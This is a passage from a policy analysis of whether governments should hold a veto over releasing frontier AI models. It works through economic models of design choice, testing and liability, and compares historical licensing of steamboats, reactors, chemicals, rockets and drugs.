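The veto influences the developer's choice of design. The developer loses the sale if harm exceeds the limit, which cuts B's value to the developer by 80. If the chance of the bad outcome were above about 52%, the developer would choose A without any further rule. But the developer bears little of the harm below the limit. In the approved case it bears 1.9 and the households bear 188.1. Its expected gain therefore exceeds society's by *N* times the expected harm that the veto allows, here 99 × 0.95 = 94.05. The general proof relies on this gap growing with novelty. If society would do at least as well with the more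 novel of two designs, the developer would do strictly better with it. The developer therefore never chooses a less novel design than society's best, and will often choose a more novel one.

The paper correctly calls approval "insufficient", but in this example the veto still improves society's result from −2,385 to 10. A perfect policy would add another 90. Most of the gain comes from blocking the bad version of B.

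In a September 2024 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues examine a regulator that announces it will reject every design except the best one. A developer that believed this would build A. But once B exists and a test has shown φ² = 1.9, rejecting it would forgo a gain of 20 for society, so the regulator is tempted to approve it. A developer that foresees this builds B anyway. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent. A real regulator that expects to face the same companies for years has more reason to carry out its threat. Legislators could also write a limit on designs into law, but they would have to know the best design in advance. A cap on novelty does give the best result in the simplest version of the model, where nobody can test a system before an irreversible release.

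The developer can also choose a design that isn't novel enough. Suppose design C has *u* = 100 and a certain φ² of 0.9, while design D has *u* = 250 and is equally likely to have no harm or φ² = 600. D needs a test, and the delay loses 30% of its lifetime value. C is worth 99.1 to the developer and only 10 to society. D is worth 0.7 × 125 = 87.5 to both. The developer builds C, and a regulator that judges each product on its merits has to approve it because its harm is just under the limit. Here the less novel design causes more of the harm that the veto doesn't prevent, so the condition in the proof fails. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a similar possibility for unregulated markets, where a developer may try less bold designs than a planner who tests carefully and withdraws failures.

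### Adding liability

If the developer must also pay for the harm to households, *N*φ², an approved B brings it 210 − 1.9 − 188.1 = 20. B has only an even chance of approval, so its expected value falls to 10 and the developer switches to A. In the other example the developer switches from C to D, because liability makes it pay for harm but doesn't penalize novelty.

Under full liability, the developer's gain equals society's in every case, so the developer designs, tests and releases the technology as society would want. The regulator then doesn't need a veto. But this requires the developer to be able to pay for the harm it causes, which a judgment-proof developer can't do.

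Guerreiro and colleagues therefore also consider limited liability, under which damages in each period can't exceed that period's revenue. In their model, the cap causes no problem after a test. A developer whose damages would exceed its revenue without the cap would still lose all its revenue and suffer φ² itself, so it withdraws the system. Before a test, however, the cap can make it profitable to release a system that society expects to lose from. Suppose a design has *u* = 210 and an even chance of no harm or φ² = 50. If the developer sells it to everyone untested, it expects to pay 105 in damages and suffer 25 itself, which leaves an expected profit of 80, while society expects to lose 2,290.

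In January 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues proposed a remedy that combines compulsory testing with limited liability. The developer then chooses the right design and releases it only when release is warranted, without asking anyone's permission. Some products that are safe enough for immediate release have to wait, but Guerreiro and colleagues think this delay does little harm, since a test usually takes up a small part of a product's life.

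The paper's summary table compares six arrangements. The version below adds the veto, which appears in the paper's result on approval but not in that table.

| Who controls testing and release? | Liability | Design | Testing | Release after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer controls both | None | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Developer controls both | Limited | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Developer controls both | Full | Right | Right | Right |
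| Regulator always requires a test, developer decides on release | None | Wrong | Right* | Wrong |
| Regulator always requires a test, developer decides on release | Limited | Right* | Right* | Right |
| Regulator always requires a test, developer decides on release | Full | Right* | Right* | Right |
| Regulator controls both (a veto) | None | Wrong | Right | Right |

"Wrong" means the choice can differ from what is best for society. The asterisk means the choice is right only if society would want a test.

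A veto and limited liability also work well together. An accurate regulator never approves a tested system that does more harm than good, and in this model the developer's revenue equals the good the system does. The developer can therefore always pay for the harm from a system that has passed its test. For system B, it owes 188.1 and has 210. The veto blocks systems whose harm would be more than the developer could pay for, and liability gives the developer a reason to take into account the harm from the systems that are approved.

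### How much depends on the assumptions?

The least realistic assumption is that a tiny test reveals φ exactly. Suppose that after testing a system with *u* = 210, everyone still sees a 10% chance that φ² = 50 and otherwise expects no harm. Under limited liability, the developer expects to pay 21 in damages and suffer 5 in harm itself, so it releases the system and expects to keep 184, while society expects to lose 290. In the September 2024 version, which allows for such doubt, Guerreiro and colleagues found that limited liability no longer leads to the right release decision. A regulator with a veto would block this system because its expected φ² of 5 is above the limit of 2.1. So the January proposal to do without a veto works only if the tests are very good. Tests on ordinary customers may be especially poor at revealing what a skilled attacker could do with an AI model.

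The regulator has to know *u* as well as φ, since the limit depends on both. If it accepts a developer's claim that *u* is 210 when it is really 150, it will approve a system with φ² = 1.9, and society will lose 40. Liability avoids this problem because the developer compares the damages with its own revenue, so nobody else needs to know *u*. But a court must still measure the harm, which Guerreiro and colleagues admit would be difficult and expensive.

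The assumption that the developer suffers like a household is also odd, because a company's shareholders may live far from the damage. In the May 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues let the developer's exposure be either the same as a household's or zero. With zero exposure, an unregulated developer never withdraws a system that people will pay for. The problem with approval remains, since B would then bring the developer 105, still more than A. But limited liability becomes less reliable, even after a perfect test, because a developer that owes damages equal to its revenue neither gains nor loses by selling. Guerreiro and colleagues have to assume that it withdraws.

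Finally, the model assumes a single developer that captures the whole benefit of its product, whereas competition usually leaves some of that benefit to customers. Suppose a system has *u* = 100 and φ² = 0.5, so release is worth 50 to society, but competition limits the developer's revenue to 40. Under full liability, the developer would lose 10 by releasing the system, so it would withhold a product that benefits society. With a veto and no liability, the system would be released. In cases like this, Schwartzstein and Shleifer favour reducing the liability of firms that comply with regulation.

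Competition can also make good innovations harder to approve. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Callander and Li in which firms know more than the regulator about a technology's effects. An established firm, like the regulator, wants only innovations that improve on the status quo, but a new entrant has nothing to lose from a change and pushes for approval whenever it would profit. As competition increases, the regulator gets less reliable information and becomes less likely to approve good innovations.

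### When the developer and the regulator disagree

Full liability was the most successful policy in the January 2024 model, but it works only if the developer and society agree about the risk. The September version no longer assumes that they agree. Suppose *u* is 210 and the regulator expects φ² to be 3, so it expects release to leave society worse off by 90. The developer sincerely expects φ² to be 1. Even if it must pay for all the harm, it expects to gain 110, so it releases the system. If the regulator is right, the developer will regret the release only after the harm is done.

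A tax based on the regulator's estimate of the harm would do better, but it wouldn't fully correct the developer's optimism. To do that, the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommended testing and approval as a practical second-best. They found that even then, the developer would choose too novel a design under some technical conditions about how the two sides' beliefs differ.

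In versions of the paper from March 2025 onward, the developer in the model already has its system, and the only decisions left are how many people should try it first and whether it should then go on general sale. For this narrower problem, Guerreiro and colleagues find that a regulator with power over testing and release can reach the best result, and that a tax at a fixed rate per user generally can't.

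Developers want to test a technology on more people than is best for society. In the May 2026 version, a test on μ people has a probability (μ/κ)^α of revealing anything, where κ is the number needed to be sure and α is between 0 and 1. The best size depends on the ratio between the future value of the information and the loss from exposing one more person now. Developers ignore most of the harm and are more optimistic about the rest, so their ratio is higher than society's. With α = ½, a developer whose ratio is twice society's wants a test four times as large, up to a maximum of κ people. A single tax rate would shrink different developers' tests by different amounts and leave most of them the wrong size. If the regulator instead caps the number of users at the best size for society, every developer will go exactly up to the cap, and the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes.

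Financial regulators already use something similar, called "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms try new products on a limited number of customers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea. Guerreiro and colleagues also point to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a sign that AI developers sometimes limit a release to learn about its risks. They recall that when they first presented the paper, many people found this behaviour implausible.

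If the developer can't reverse a release, as with published weights, there is no second decision to make, so the best policy is to allow the release only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. Design B would fail this test by a wide margin, with an expected φ² of 25.95 against a limit of 2.1.

The policy in the May 2026 result is optimal according to the regulator's beliefs, which may be wrong. If the optimistic developer in the earlier example is right and φ² is 1, the policy blocks a system that would have brought society a gain of 110. The model shows how a regulator can get the outcome it wants without knowing what the developer believes, but it doesn't establish whose forecast is better.

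The result also doesn't answer the objection from January 2024, because the developer no longer has a design to choose. Real AI developers do choose designs. For example, a company might have to decide whether to train a model on detailed virology data that would make it more useful both to drug companies and to someone trying to build a weapon. A veto gives the company a reason to avoid a model that regulators would block, but much less reason to prefer the safer of two models that would both pass. There is therefore still a case for holding developers liable for harm from approved models.

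### When the veto itself leads firms to test

In these models the regulator orders the test, but in other models of approval the firm decides how much to test, and the veto makes testing worthwhile. Carpenter and Ezell attribute this result to Carpenter and Ting (2007) and Henry and Ottaviani (2019). A regulator usually wants stronger evidence before a launch than the firm does, so the firm runs experiments it would otherwise skip.

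Suppose a firm thinks its product is 70% likely to be safe and would earn 100 by selling it. Without regulation, it sells the product untested. Now suppose a regulator won't approve the product without a test that would reveal any danger, and the test costs 10. The firm pays for the test, because it expects to earn 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 and would earn nothing without approval. If the test cost 80, the firm would abandon the product, even though it was probably safe. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval regulation comes from the experiments, and little from the agency's decision.

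The firm in Carpenter and Ting's model initially knows more about the product than the regulator, but everyone can see all of its experiments. If the firm could hide experiments, it could repeat a test until it got a good result and report only that one. Drug companies would find this difficult, since clinical trials involve hospitals, outside scientists and a regulator that knows about each trial. An AI developer can run thousands of tests on its own computers without any outsider knowing. A veto over AI would therefore create weaker incentives for honest testing than a veto over drugs, unless the regulator could see the developer's records or run its own tests.

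Repeated dealings with the regulator can partly make up for the weak incentives over design. Carpenter and Ezell say that drug companies earn most from their newest products and always have more on the way. A good reputation with the regulator makes approval faster and more likely, so even a profitable company has a strong reason to behave well. Frontier developers also depend on a steady stream of new models. If a developer kept submitting designs like B, each only just acceptable, the regulator might be slower and more suspicious the next time, and the cost of that delay could easily outweigh the extra 4.05 the developer earns by choosing B over A.

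## Is blocking dangerous technology a traditional function of government?

Supporters of a veto over AI often argue that governments already license aircraft, reactors and rockets, so licensing a dangerous AI model would be nothing new. Amodei would model the regulation of frontier AI on agencies like the US Federal Aviation Administration. According to *Frontier AI Regulation*, AI companies should have to prove that their riskiest models are safe enough, as drug, aviation and nuclear power companies do for their products.

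Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. A government may prevent serious harm to people who have not consented to it.
2. Governments have long done so by requiring permission in advance, as well as by punishing people afterwards.
3. A new technology that threatens the same kind of harm falls under the same rule.

Few people dispute that governments may protect third parties from serious harm, but governments have blocked dangerous technologies less consistently than one would expect of a traditional function. Whether blocking a new technology fits that tradition depends largely on how closely the technology resembles older ones.

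### Mill, nuisance and the police power

The usual moral foundation for this power is the harm principle from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that the only good reason to coerce an adult is to prevent harm to others. People may risk their own lives, and the lives of others who freely agree and know the danger. On this view, a steamboat captain may risk his own life with a bad boiler, but the government may stop him from endangering people on the bank.

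Mill was much less keen on requiring permission. He accepted that governments should take precautions against crime, but he thought this power far easier to abuse than the power to punish, because almost any freedom could help somebody commit a crime. For example, he thought the state should ban poison if people used it only for murder. Because poison also has innocent uses, he would instead have made sellers label it and record who bought it and why. He opposed always requiring a doctor's certificate because that would burden honest buyers.

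A model that finds flaws in software resembles Mill's poison because both a hospital's security staff and criminals can use it. His solution suits a product that can kill a few people at a time and can be traced to its buyer, but it is less convincing if one untraceable customer could harm thousands.

Courts and officials stopped dangerous activities long before Mill. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as a road or a river, and officials can prosecute the offender or ask a court to stop the activity. Courts can also forbid a nuisance before it happens, but they have traditionally wanted strong evidence that harm is coming. Nuisance law therefore resembles a veto exercised through a court order.

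American states also have a general authority, called the police power, to protect public health, safety and welfare. In *Commonwealth v. Alger* (1851), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction of a man who had built a wharf on his own land, past a line the legislature had drawn in Boston harbour. Nobody had shown that the wharf obstructed ships. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw reasoned that owners hold property on condition that they don't use it to injure others, and that legislators may set a clear rule in advance instead of judging each wharf separately. William Novak's *The People's Welfare* (1996) documents how widely nineteenth-century American towns and states used such powers, for example to regulate gunpowder storage.

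### Four licensing regimes

The US federal government has no general police power, so its safety laws usually rest on its authority to regulate interstate commerce. Four of these laws show how differently permission systems can work.

| Law | What prompted it | What the applicant must show | Who decides | If officials stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 | Boiler explosions | An inspector's opinion that the boat is sound | Inspectors chosen by a judge | The boat may not run |
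| Steamboats, 1852 | More explosions | The boiler withstands a pressure test | Federal inspectors | The boat may not carry passengers |
| Nuclear reactors, 1954 | Plans for private nuclear power | Adequate protection of public health and safety | A federal commission | Nobody may build or run the reactor |
| New chemicals, 1976 | Pollution by industrial chemicals | Little, unless officials object | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Production may begin after 90 days |
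| New chemicals, 2016 | Weaknesses in the 1976 law | Enough for the EPA to judge the risk | EPA | Production may not begin |
| Rocket launches, 1984 | Plans for private launches | Risk to the public below fixed limits | Transportation Department, through the FAA | The rocket may not fly |

Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports that Alabama passed the first state law on steamboat inspection in 1826 and other states followed, but these laws applied only to travel within each state and had almost no effect. In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, killing 151 people. That July Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months.

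The act didn't say how to inspect a boiler, and inspectors' only pay for the work was $5 a visit from the owner. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes many of these inspections as perfunctory or fraudulent. Even a careful look at a boiler was nearly useless without a pressure test. The act also had a liability rule, under which courts would presume that the owner of a burst boiler had been negligent unless the owner proved otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because they couldn't have collected damages from the typical owner.

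Seven steamboat explosions killed more than 700 people in eight months, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The U.S. Congress responded with a much stronger law. Inspectors now tested each boiler by filling it with water under pressure, and a boiler meant to run at 110 pounds per square inch had to withstand 165. An inspector who refused a certificate had to give written reasons, and the owner could appeal to a supervising inspector within 30 days. No other board could inspect the boat until the owner had fixed the faults, so owners couldn't avoid repairs by finding a more lenient board.

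Langlois and colleagues compared explosions with the distance people travelled on western rivers. There was about one explosion for every 42 million person-miles in 1838, one for every 127 million in 1852, and one for every 459 million in 1853, the first full year under the stronger 1852 act. The explosion rate had therefore fallen by two-thirds before that act took effect. Langlois and colleagues credit better pumps and gauges, among other things, and find no detectable effect of the 1838 act. They projected the earlier trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the 1852 act. Actual explosions were 77% below the projection in 1853 and 42% below it in 1860. This is fairly good evidence that the 1852 act worked, though with only eight years of data it is hard to separate its effect from other changes at the time.

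The steamboat laws are a weaker precedent for protecting outsiders than they appear, because Congress was mainly protecting passengers, who had bought tickets. Most explosions happened at or near docks, where they could hurt people on shore. Boats without passengers posed this danger too, but they stayed under the weak 1838 system for years after 1852.

### Reactors, chemicals and the cost of refusing

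Nuclear licensing is a closer match, because a reactor endangers neighbours who may never buy its electricity. Congress required licences without waiting for an accident, in the same law that ended the government's monopoly on reactors and let private companies build them, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Since 1975, the power to refuse a licence has belonged to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose five members the president appoints.

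Figures in a May 2025 executive order on reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggest how much licensing can limit deployment. Companies completed 133 reactors that the US government authorised between 1954 and 1978. Of the reactors it authorised later, only two had entered commercial operation by the time of the order.

Researchers disagree about how much of this decline regulation caused. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that tightening rules, often imposed on half-built plants, had quadrupled the inflation-adjusted cost of a reactor. Eash-Gates and colleagues found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) that "soft" costs such as supervising workers made up more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. They attributed only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings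 to safety rules. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) that costs had fallen in South Korea, which also licenses its reactors. Critics questioned the Korean data, but if the finding is right, a government can hold a veto over reactors without making them unaffordable.

Blocking a nuclear reactor can also harm third parties. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide, mostly by replacing fuels that pollute the air. That figure doesn't measure the effect of licensing, but wherever licensing meant to protect a reactor's neighbours kept a coal plant running, people downwind of the plant breathed its pollution.

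Peter Huber argued in *The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation* (1983) that governments generally require proof that a new product is safe, but usually have to prove that an old product is dangerous before they can remove it. Strict screening of new products can therefore protect older and worse technologies from competition.

Chemicals fit Huber's description well. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without review. The maker of a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before starting production, but it didn't have to run any safety tests first and could go ahead if the agency did nothing. The EPA could require tests only if it showed that the chemical might be dangerous, which is hard to show without tests, or that many people would be exposed to it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for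 Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that only about 15% of notices contained any health or safety test data. The EPA had acted to reduce the risks of roughly one in nine of the new chemicals it had reviewed.

In 2016 Congress reversed the default, so the EPA now has to reach a decision on every new chemical before production starts. If it misses the 90-day deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait. In a 2023 report, the GAO found that the agency had typically met the deadline less than 10% of the time since 2017, and blamed poor workforce planning for some of the delay. The backlog holds up chemicals that may be harmless, including some that could replace more dangerous ones.

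### How a rocket gets permission to fly

Rocket licensing has the clearest numerical standard of the four. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) explains that the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 required the Transportation Department both to promote private launches and to protect the public from them. Regulators try to keep the danger to a small fraction of the risks people already accept in daily life, such as the risk that cars pose to pedestrians.

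The main limits, as they stood on 13 August 2026 in eCFR's *Safety criteria* (eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations), apply to each launch:

- The expected number of casualties among the public must not exceed 1 in 10,000.
- The chance of a casualty for any one member of the public must not exceed 1 in a million.

A casualty here means a death or serious injury. The first limit excludes people in aircraft, who have a separate limit, and workers at neighbouring sites have looser limits.

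To show that a launch meets these limits, the company has to model what happens when the rocket fails. The analyses listed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) include normal and faulty flight paths, the probability of failure, the debris, and where people are. For one kind of failure and one place on the ground, the expected number of casualties is roughly

*E* = *p* × *q* × *A* × *D*

where *p* is the probability of the failure, *q* is the chance that debris then lands in that place, *A* is the area within which the debris would kill or seriously injure someone, and *D* is the number of people per unit of area.

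Suppose a rocket has a 5% chance of failing, and a failure has a 1% chance of dropping debris on a coastal district with 50 people per square kilometre. If the debris endangers 0.002 square kilometres, then *E* = 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 50 = 0.00005, or half the limit. If the district had 150 people per square kilometre, *E* would be 0.00015 and the rocket couldn't fly on that path. The company could choose another route or make the rocket more reliable. A real assessment adds up the results for many failures and places, and includes explosions and toxic gas as well as debris.

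The individual limit protects people in sparsely populated places. Suppose four people live in a lone house under the flight path, and each has a 3 in a million chance of becoming a casualty. Together they add only 12 in a million to the expected number of casualties, well below the limit of 1 in 10,000, but the launch still breaks the individual limit because each of them faces three times the permitted risk.

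Another rule covers unlikely disasters. If a failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average, the company must be able to abort the flight, for example by destroying the rocket, or prove that the vehicle is exceptionally reliable. The first version of the coastal example is exactly at this limit, since 0.01 × 0.002 × 50 = 0.001. This calculation leaves out the 5% chance of failure, so a company can't meet the limit just by claiming that its rocket rarely fails.

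Proving reliability is nearly impossible for a new kind of vehicle. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2026) cites guidance that would require about 87,000 flights without a failure, but the FAA had licensed 54 reentries, in which a spacecraft returns to Earth. The committee says these vehicles routinely need waivers or other exemptions from the rule, because they can't avoid flying over people and blowing one up would only scatter the debris.

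Rocket licensing protects paying passengers much less than the public. Under the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements*, the company must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and they must consent in writing to the risk. Until 2028, the department may restrict a design or practice to protect them only if it has already caused a serious injury or a dangerous incident. This is close to Mill's distinction between people who accept a risk and people who don't. It makes rocket licensing the best precedent here for a veto that protects third parties.

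The limits apply to each launch, so the total risk can grow with the industry. The FAA authorised 204 launches and reentries in fiscal 2025 and expects 507 a year by 2036, according to Walsh in *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing*. If each used its full risk allowance, expected casualties would rise from one every 49 years to one every 20. The FAA suggested an annual risk budget for the whole industry, but the rulemaking committee couldn't agree on it. If a regulator approved AI models one at a time, the total risk could likewise keep growing even if each model was acceptable.

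### Changes to launch licensing in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Transportation Department to "reevaluate, amend or rescind" its launch rules as appropriate, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Trump Issues Executive Order on Commercial Space*. In March 2026 the rulemaking committee asked the FAA to consider raising the risk limits. It argued that the limits had come from government launch sites more than 15 years earlier, that the FAA now counted the danger to more ships without raising the total risk allowed, and that the limits might rule out launches from inland sites. These points are reasonable, but the committee's members came largely from the industry that would benefit from higher limits.

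The casualty limits hadn't changed by mid-August, but on 30 July the FAA proposed waiving requirements under 13 other laws for launch and reentry licences. *Cleared for Launch* (Inman, Stimers and Perry, 2026) lists the laws, most of which are environmental, including the Clean Air Act, the Noise Control Act and the Endangered Species Act. Noise and dirty air also harm third parties, so the proposal would keep the government's power to block launches over the risk of falling debris while weakening its control over other harms to the same neighbours. The paper also reports that the NRC has proposed narrower environmental reviews for its own licences, with deadlines and page limits.

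### How often do regulators refuse?

Regulators rarely refuse approval outright. The NRC's licensing board first refused an operating licence in January 1984, for the Byron plant in Illinois, and approved the plant later that year after further hearings. In 2022 the NRC rejected an application from the reactor company Oklo because Oklo had not provided enough information. The EPA usually permits new chemicals subject to conditions, such as limits on how much may enter rivers. Langlois and colleagues measured steamboat explosions, not refusals.

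The FAA seldom refuses a launch or reentry licence outright, according to Boing Boing's *What goes up may not come back down without a re-entry permit* (2023). It did refuse one to Varda Space Industries, which hadn't shown that the return of its small orbiting laboratory would comply with the rules. Varda had launched the laboratory in June 2023 without permission to bring it back. The company got its licence in February 2024, and the capsule landed safely in Utah a week later, as SpaceNews reported.

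By the time the FAA refused to let the capsule return, it had lost its safest option, which was to keep the capsule on the ground. Without permission for a controlled return, a spacecraft may eventually fall uncontrolled, which the FAA considers likely to be riskier. The agency now checks before launch whether a spacecraft can return safely. A government that waits to act until a model's weights have been published similarly loses the option of keeping them unpublished.

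A low refusal rate could mean that the regulator is too lenient, or that companies fix their products before applying and abandon those with no chance of approval. Official figures on speed are just as hard to interpret. The FAA (2024) said that it decided 98% of launch applications within the legal limit of 180 days. But the 180 days don't include the consultation required before a company applies, and the FAA can pause the count while it waits for information.

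### Technologies that nobody had to approve

Many important technologies spread without a regulator approving them first. Thomas Edison needed the city's permission to dig up the streets for his Pearl Street power station, which opened in New York in 1882, but no safety regulator had approved the generators. Programmers have mostly published software without asking permission, and the first websites went up the same way. In 1997 the Clinton administration adopted this approach as policy for internet commerce, saying that the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions.

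Adam Thierer defends this tradition in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise. He thinks planning around worst cases prevents the best cases from happening. Nobody in 1990 could have told a licensing board what the web would be used for. Thierer allows exceptions when someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, so he and supporters of a veto disagree largely about who must prove what, and how strong the proof must be.

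Electricity also shows how governments deal with problems as they arise. In October 1889, a lineman named John Feeks was electrocuted among Manhattan's overhead wires in front of a crowd. After a court fight with the power companies, the city cut down dangerous wires. Insurers, who were paying for electrical fires, backed an equipment-testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. These responses worked because a bad wire killed a few people at a time, everyone could see the cause, and a city crew could remove it.

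Leaded petrol had none of those advantages. American companies began selling it in 1923 and suspended sales in 1925 after several workers making the additive died. A committee appointed by the surgeon general studied about 250 men and found no good grounds for a ban, so sales resumed. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead from petrol. Thierer's approach did badly here, but a veto might have done no better, because a regulator relying on the committee's study could well have approved the fuel.

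### What can a precedent prove?

A government veto over technology would not be a radical break with American practice. Congress has required permission for dangerous machines since 1838, and companies have built large industries under such laws. A licence can also make a technology available for the first time, as it did for private reactors.

But governments have also made bad use of powers that were lawful and had precedent. England required printers to obtain a licence for most of the seventeenth century, until Parliament let the system lapse in 1695. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 protected bystanders by requiring someone to carry a red flag ahead of each self-propelled road vehicle. Parliament freed light vehicles from such rules in 1896.

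The precedents also differ on whether the government must approve a product before release. Amodei compares AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs. In the United States, aircraft and drugs need prior approval, but carmakers certify their own vehicles and the government intervenes afterwards with recalls. Someone who thinks AI is like a car could therefore accept the argument from tradition and still reject a veto before release. Amodei adds that the most powerful systems may come to look more like nuclear materials, which would call for stricter rules than he now proposes.

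Having a test that could detect the danger seems to have mattered most in these cases. The steamboat law of 1838 gave inspectors a veto but no useful test, and Langlois and colleagues found no benefit from it. The 1852 law added the pressure test, and explosions fell. Rocket regulators can estimate the danger from the physics of falling debris and a map of where people live. Regulators of an AI model would need to predict what millions of users, some of them malicious, will manage to do with it.

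## What have drug and aircraft approval achieved, and at what cost?

People who want governments to approve AI models before release usually cite the US Food and Drug Administration or the Federal Aviation Administration as examples. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) lists several of these people, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. The evidence is better for drug approval than for aircraft approval because researchers can compare countries that regulated drugs differently at the same time, while nearly every country certifies airliners in much the same way.

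### How the FDA got its veto

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and had checked the mixture's taste but not its safety. No law required a safety test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. FDA inspectors could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that the product contained alcohol.

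A 1938 act of Congress required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. A company could then start selling the drug unless the FDA rejected the application within 60 days (Seidman 1977, *The Politics of Policy Analysis*).

In September 1960 the FDA received an application for thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, kept asking for better evidence. While she waited, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application. Thalidomide harmed some 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA never refused the application (Cato Institute, 2024). Two drug researchers cited in the Cato article think the agency would probably have approved thalidomide even under the tougher law that followed. If they are right, Kelsey's delay protected Americans mainly by allowing time for evidence to arrive from other countries.

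The 1938 law also let companies hand out unapproved drugs for "investigational" use with almost no supervision. According to Seidman, 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets this way. About 20,000 patients took them, and ten babies had deformities as a result.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 closed the gap by giving the FDA control over human trials. They also ended the automatic approval of drugs the FDA had not objected to in time, and required companies to prove that a drug worked. The last requirement had little to do with thalidomide. It grew out of Senator Estes Kefauver's investigation, begun in 1959, into overpriced drugs of doubtful value, though the thalidomide scandal gave him the votes to pass it.

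### From the first test to withdrawal

A new drug now goes through roughly these steps:

1. The company tests the substance in the laboratory and on animals, then applies to test it on people.
2. In phase 1, a few dozen volunteers take the drug so that researchers can find a safe dose.
3. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, and researchers look for benefits and side effects.
4. In phase 3, researchers usually assign hundreds or thousands of patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment.
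5. The company sends everything to the FDA. Reviewers check the data and sometimes consult outside experts. They aim to decide within ten months, or six for priority drugs, after an initial 60-day check.
6. The FDA approves the drug or sends a letter explaining what is wrong.
7. After approval, the company must report side effects. The FDA can require further studies, demand stronger warnings, restrict prescribing or withdraw its approval.

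Most candidates fail long before the sixth step. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) cites estimates that one in three drugs entering human trials reached the market in the 1950s, and fewer than one in ten by the 1970s.

Withdrawal is the weakest stage. The FDA normally has to offer the company a hearing first, so it mostly persuades companies to withdraw drugs voluntarily. The AI Now report concludes that the agency's power peaks before a drug enters the market and drops significantly afterwards. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 4.2% of the drugs Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 later left the market for safety reasons, and it cites a US study that put the figure at 2.9%. Neither figure includes unsafe drugs that nobody identified.

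### Fewer new drugs after 1962

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) estimated how much of that fall the 1962 amendments had caused. He used a statistical model in which companies introduced more drugs when they expected a bigger market. Fitted to the years before the law, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. Peltzman attributed the whole difference between the predicted and actual numbers to the amendments.

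Patients could still have gained from the 1962 law if the drugs it kept off the market were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would give up on a useless drug after a few years' experience. If the law was screening such drugs out, demand should have dropped noticeably faster for drugs introduced before 1962 than for later ones, but he found only a tiny difference. From prices and sales, he estimated that each year's new drugs had been worth about $491 million to consumers before the law and $82 million after it. The net loss, roughly $330–400 million a year depending on how long the benefits lasted, was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

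Grabowski and colleagues objected that other things had changed at the same time. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies, safety science had become more elaborate and expensive, and researchers might have been running out of easy discoveries. They used Britain, where regulation stayed looser until 1971, to estimate what would have happened without the American law. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell by a factor of 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. The ratio suggests that the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Their fuller estimates were that it multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase.

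At Senate hearings in 1973, critics attacked the other half of Peltzman's argument. Senator Gaylord Nelson said that doctors often prescribed badly, so sales couldn't show what a drug was worth. The FDA said that the number of truly important new drugs had held steady. Peltzman replied that the FDA's criteria were subjective, and that an unpublished version of the agency's own list showed a decline.

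Peltzman's 1973 paper also left out safety. He considered it in a longer study and found that the amendments had brought no significant safety benefit by then, but he had to guess how many disasters they had prevented. He was probably right that the amendments kept useful drugs from patients, but he probably overestimated how many.

### Faster reviews after 1992

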